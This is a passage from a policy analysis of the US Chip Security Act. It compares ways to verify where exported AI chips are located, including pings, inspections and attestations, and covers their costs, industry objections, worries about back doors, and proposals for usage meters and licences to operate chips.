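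A company can instead attest at regular intervals that all its chips are accounted for. To qualify, it must have its headquarters in the United States, belong to a company that does, or have Commerce's approval as reliable. An American parent company also has to show that it or its subsidiaries keep secure control of the chips throughout their operation, repair and disposal. A large American cloud company that runs its own data center in Malaysia could probably meet these requirements, but a distributor that sells servers to strangers could not.

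The last named option is a ping, in which a trusted server times a chip's reply to estimate how far away the chip is. Pings must use secure software or firmware.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares such methods. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its three authors, explained the work to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The researchers considered inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and ways to locate a chip by satellite, network connections or pings. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria.

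They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports this as a finding that pings are the cheapest option, but Feldgoise's claim is about cost-effectiveness, and a single visit to a small site might well cost less than setting up a network of servers.

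Testing so many scenarios makes sense because nobody knows how much smuggling there is. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but Feldgoise notes that such figures depend on guesses about how much goes undetected. Feldgoise also warns that pings have serious limitations and recommends following up with inspections. The two methods work well together because inspectors can use suspicious or missing replies to decide where to go.

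A company that signs an attestation still needs some way to know where its chips are, and inventory software failed CSET's security test. CSET recommends that Commerce accept any method that meets all four criteria, which would rule out an attestation based on inventory software alone.

### What it would cost

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that Commerce would need ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, for a total of $12 million through 2031. They would finish the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write the reports. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* also gives the earlier estimate of under $1 million for the pings themselves. If that estimate is right, the staff would cost far more than the pings.

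Neither number covers what chip companies would spend. The budget office expects one duty on private companies, supplying information on request, to cost less than $214 million a year, but that figure is a legal threshold, not an estimate. It left out the cost of the mechanisms because budget law doesn't count a new condition on these export licences as a mandate. Exporters already need a licence for these chips and aren't entitled to one. CSET's cost model is therefore the better guide to choosing a method, and Commerce's own report would have to analyse costs again.

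### Can chipmakers do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an earlier letter, from July, in which the association and other industry bodies called the requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated. Huizenga's June text partly meets this request by requiring Commerce to consult industry and report on feasible mechanisms before it writes the rules, but that review would come after the law had passed.

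However, Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the tracking proposals in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. A sponsor's account of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself.

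Nvidia's own conduct is stronger evidence. Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, it announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought the tool unworkable. Reuters had also found independent technical experts who agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it.

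Locating the chips of cooperative customers is easier than catching a smuggler who blocks the signal or tampers with the chip, and no public test has shown how often location pings would fail on honest customers' networks. It is still fair to call pings untested at the scale the law would require, but calling them infeasible is much harder to defend, especially since a company that can't make pings work could use inspections instead.

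### Back doors and kill switches

Foreign customers may worry more about what else a tracking system could do than about whether it is feasible. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulators cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. They also mentioned calls by US lawmakers to require tracking in chips sold overseas.

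Nvidia replied that its products had no back doors, meaning hidden ways to bypass security and gain remote access or control. It added that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). A few days later Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, confirmed that the government was discussing software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking. The two statements are compatible because Nvidia's denial was about its existing products, but Kratsios's remarks gave Chinese buyers a reason to worry about future ones.

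A ping doesn't require a back door, because the server only receives a signed reply and gains no control over the chip. Transformer argues that Nvidia treats tracking and back doors as one problem because both could make overseas customers distrust its chips and buy others. Nvidia could lose those sales even if the fear of a back door is mistaken.

The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. This overstates the June text. The relevant clause says that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, or one that meaningfully weakens its cybersecurity. The clause does not ban such mechanisms, and another clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers.

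The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that any location mechanism could add vulnerabilities to the systems that use the chips. The R Street Institute raises the same concern in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) and also objects that the defence bill leaves too little room for debate. The severity of the risk depends on the design, since inspections add no code and a ping that reuses the chip's existing signing functions adds little. Under any of the options, the government's record of every chip's location would be a tempting target for spies.

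### Where a chip is and what it does

None of this requires new silicon. The June text does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes for location verification, and recent Nvidia GPUs already have the protected key needed to sign a reply. A meter in an HBM base die or a flexHEG guarantee processor would serve a different purpose, which the bill's basic requirement does not cover.

A critic in Tech Policy Press also points out that a chip's location is weak evidence of who is using it. A GPU in Singapore would respond to a ping the same way whether it served an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

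US export rules already depend on this difference. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence from Commerce for some shipments to foreign data centers if those sites provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. According to Kasanmascheff, an operator can also need a licence if it starts supplying such companies from chips it already has. Pings can't show whether the operator complies. Inspectors could read its customer records, but they would have to trust that the records were complete. A signed meter on each chip would let them check whether the recorded jobs account for all the work the chips did.

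The required study of stronger mechanisms might eventually lead to usage meters. Commerce would have to examine ways to prevent tampering, along with any other method it considers appropriate against "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation". For each method, it would have to assess the cost, the effect on performance, the risk of new vulnerabilities and the expense of defeating the method on many chips. Proponents of usage meters could argue that a meter falls within the quoted phrase and doesn't hinder the chip. But the text doesn't mention counting operations, so Commerce could easily leave meters out of the study if it wanted to.

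There is also a case for keeping the requirement small. Lennart Heim, a compute governance researcher, has argued for tempered expectations of hardware mechanisms, and participants in a RAND workshop on the subject preferred narrow ones. Verifying only a chip's location fits that advice much better than a device that can enforce any rule the parties agree on.

### Licences to operate

Foster wants to go further than the Chip Security Act, which covers only chip tracking. The plan Foster first described to Reuters would also have prevented chips from starting up without a valid licence. Under the Act, officials who discovered a diverted chip in Shenzhen would know where it was but could not switch it off.

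Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Infobae reports that it would require licences to operate advanced processors and require each processor to verify its licence before connecting. This resembles offline licensing and has the same weakness against smugglers who already have chips. It would also give the government the kind of control that Chinese regulators accused Nvidia of building into its chips. Democrats take control of the House in January, which should improve the bill's chances there.

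A licence alone would still not show what a chip had computed. Signed usage logs would be useful for restraints that some people in the industry want. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments that agreed on a pace would need evidence of how much computing each country's developers were doing, including developers in the United States, where the Chip Security Act would not apply.
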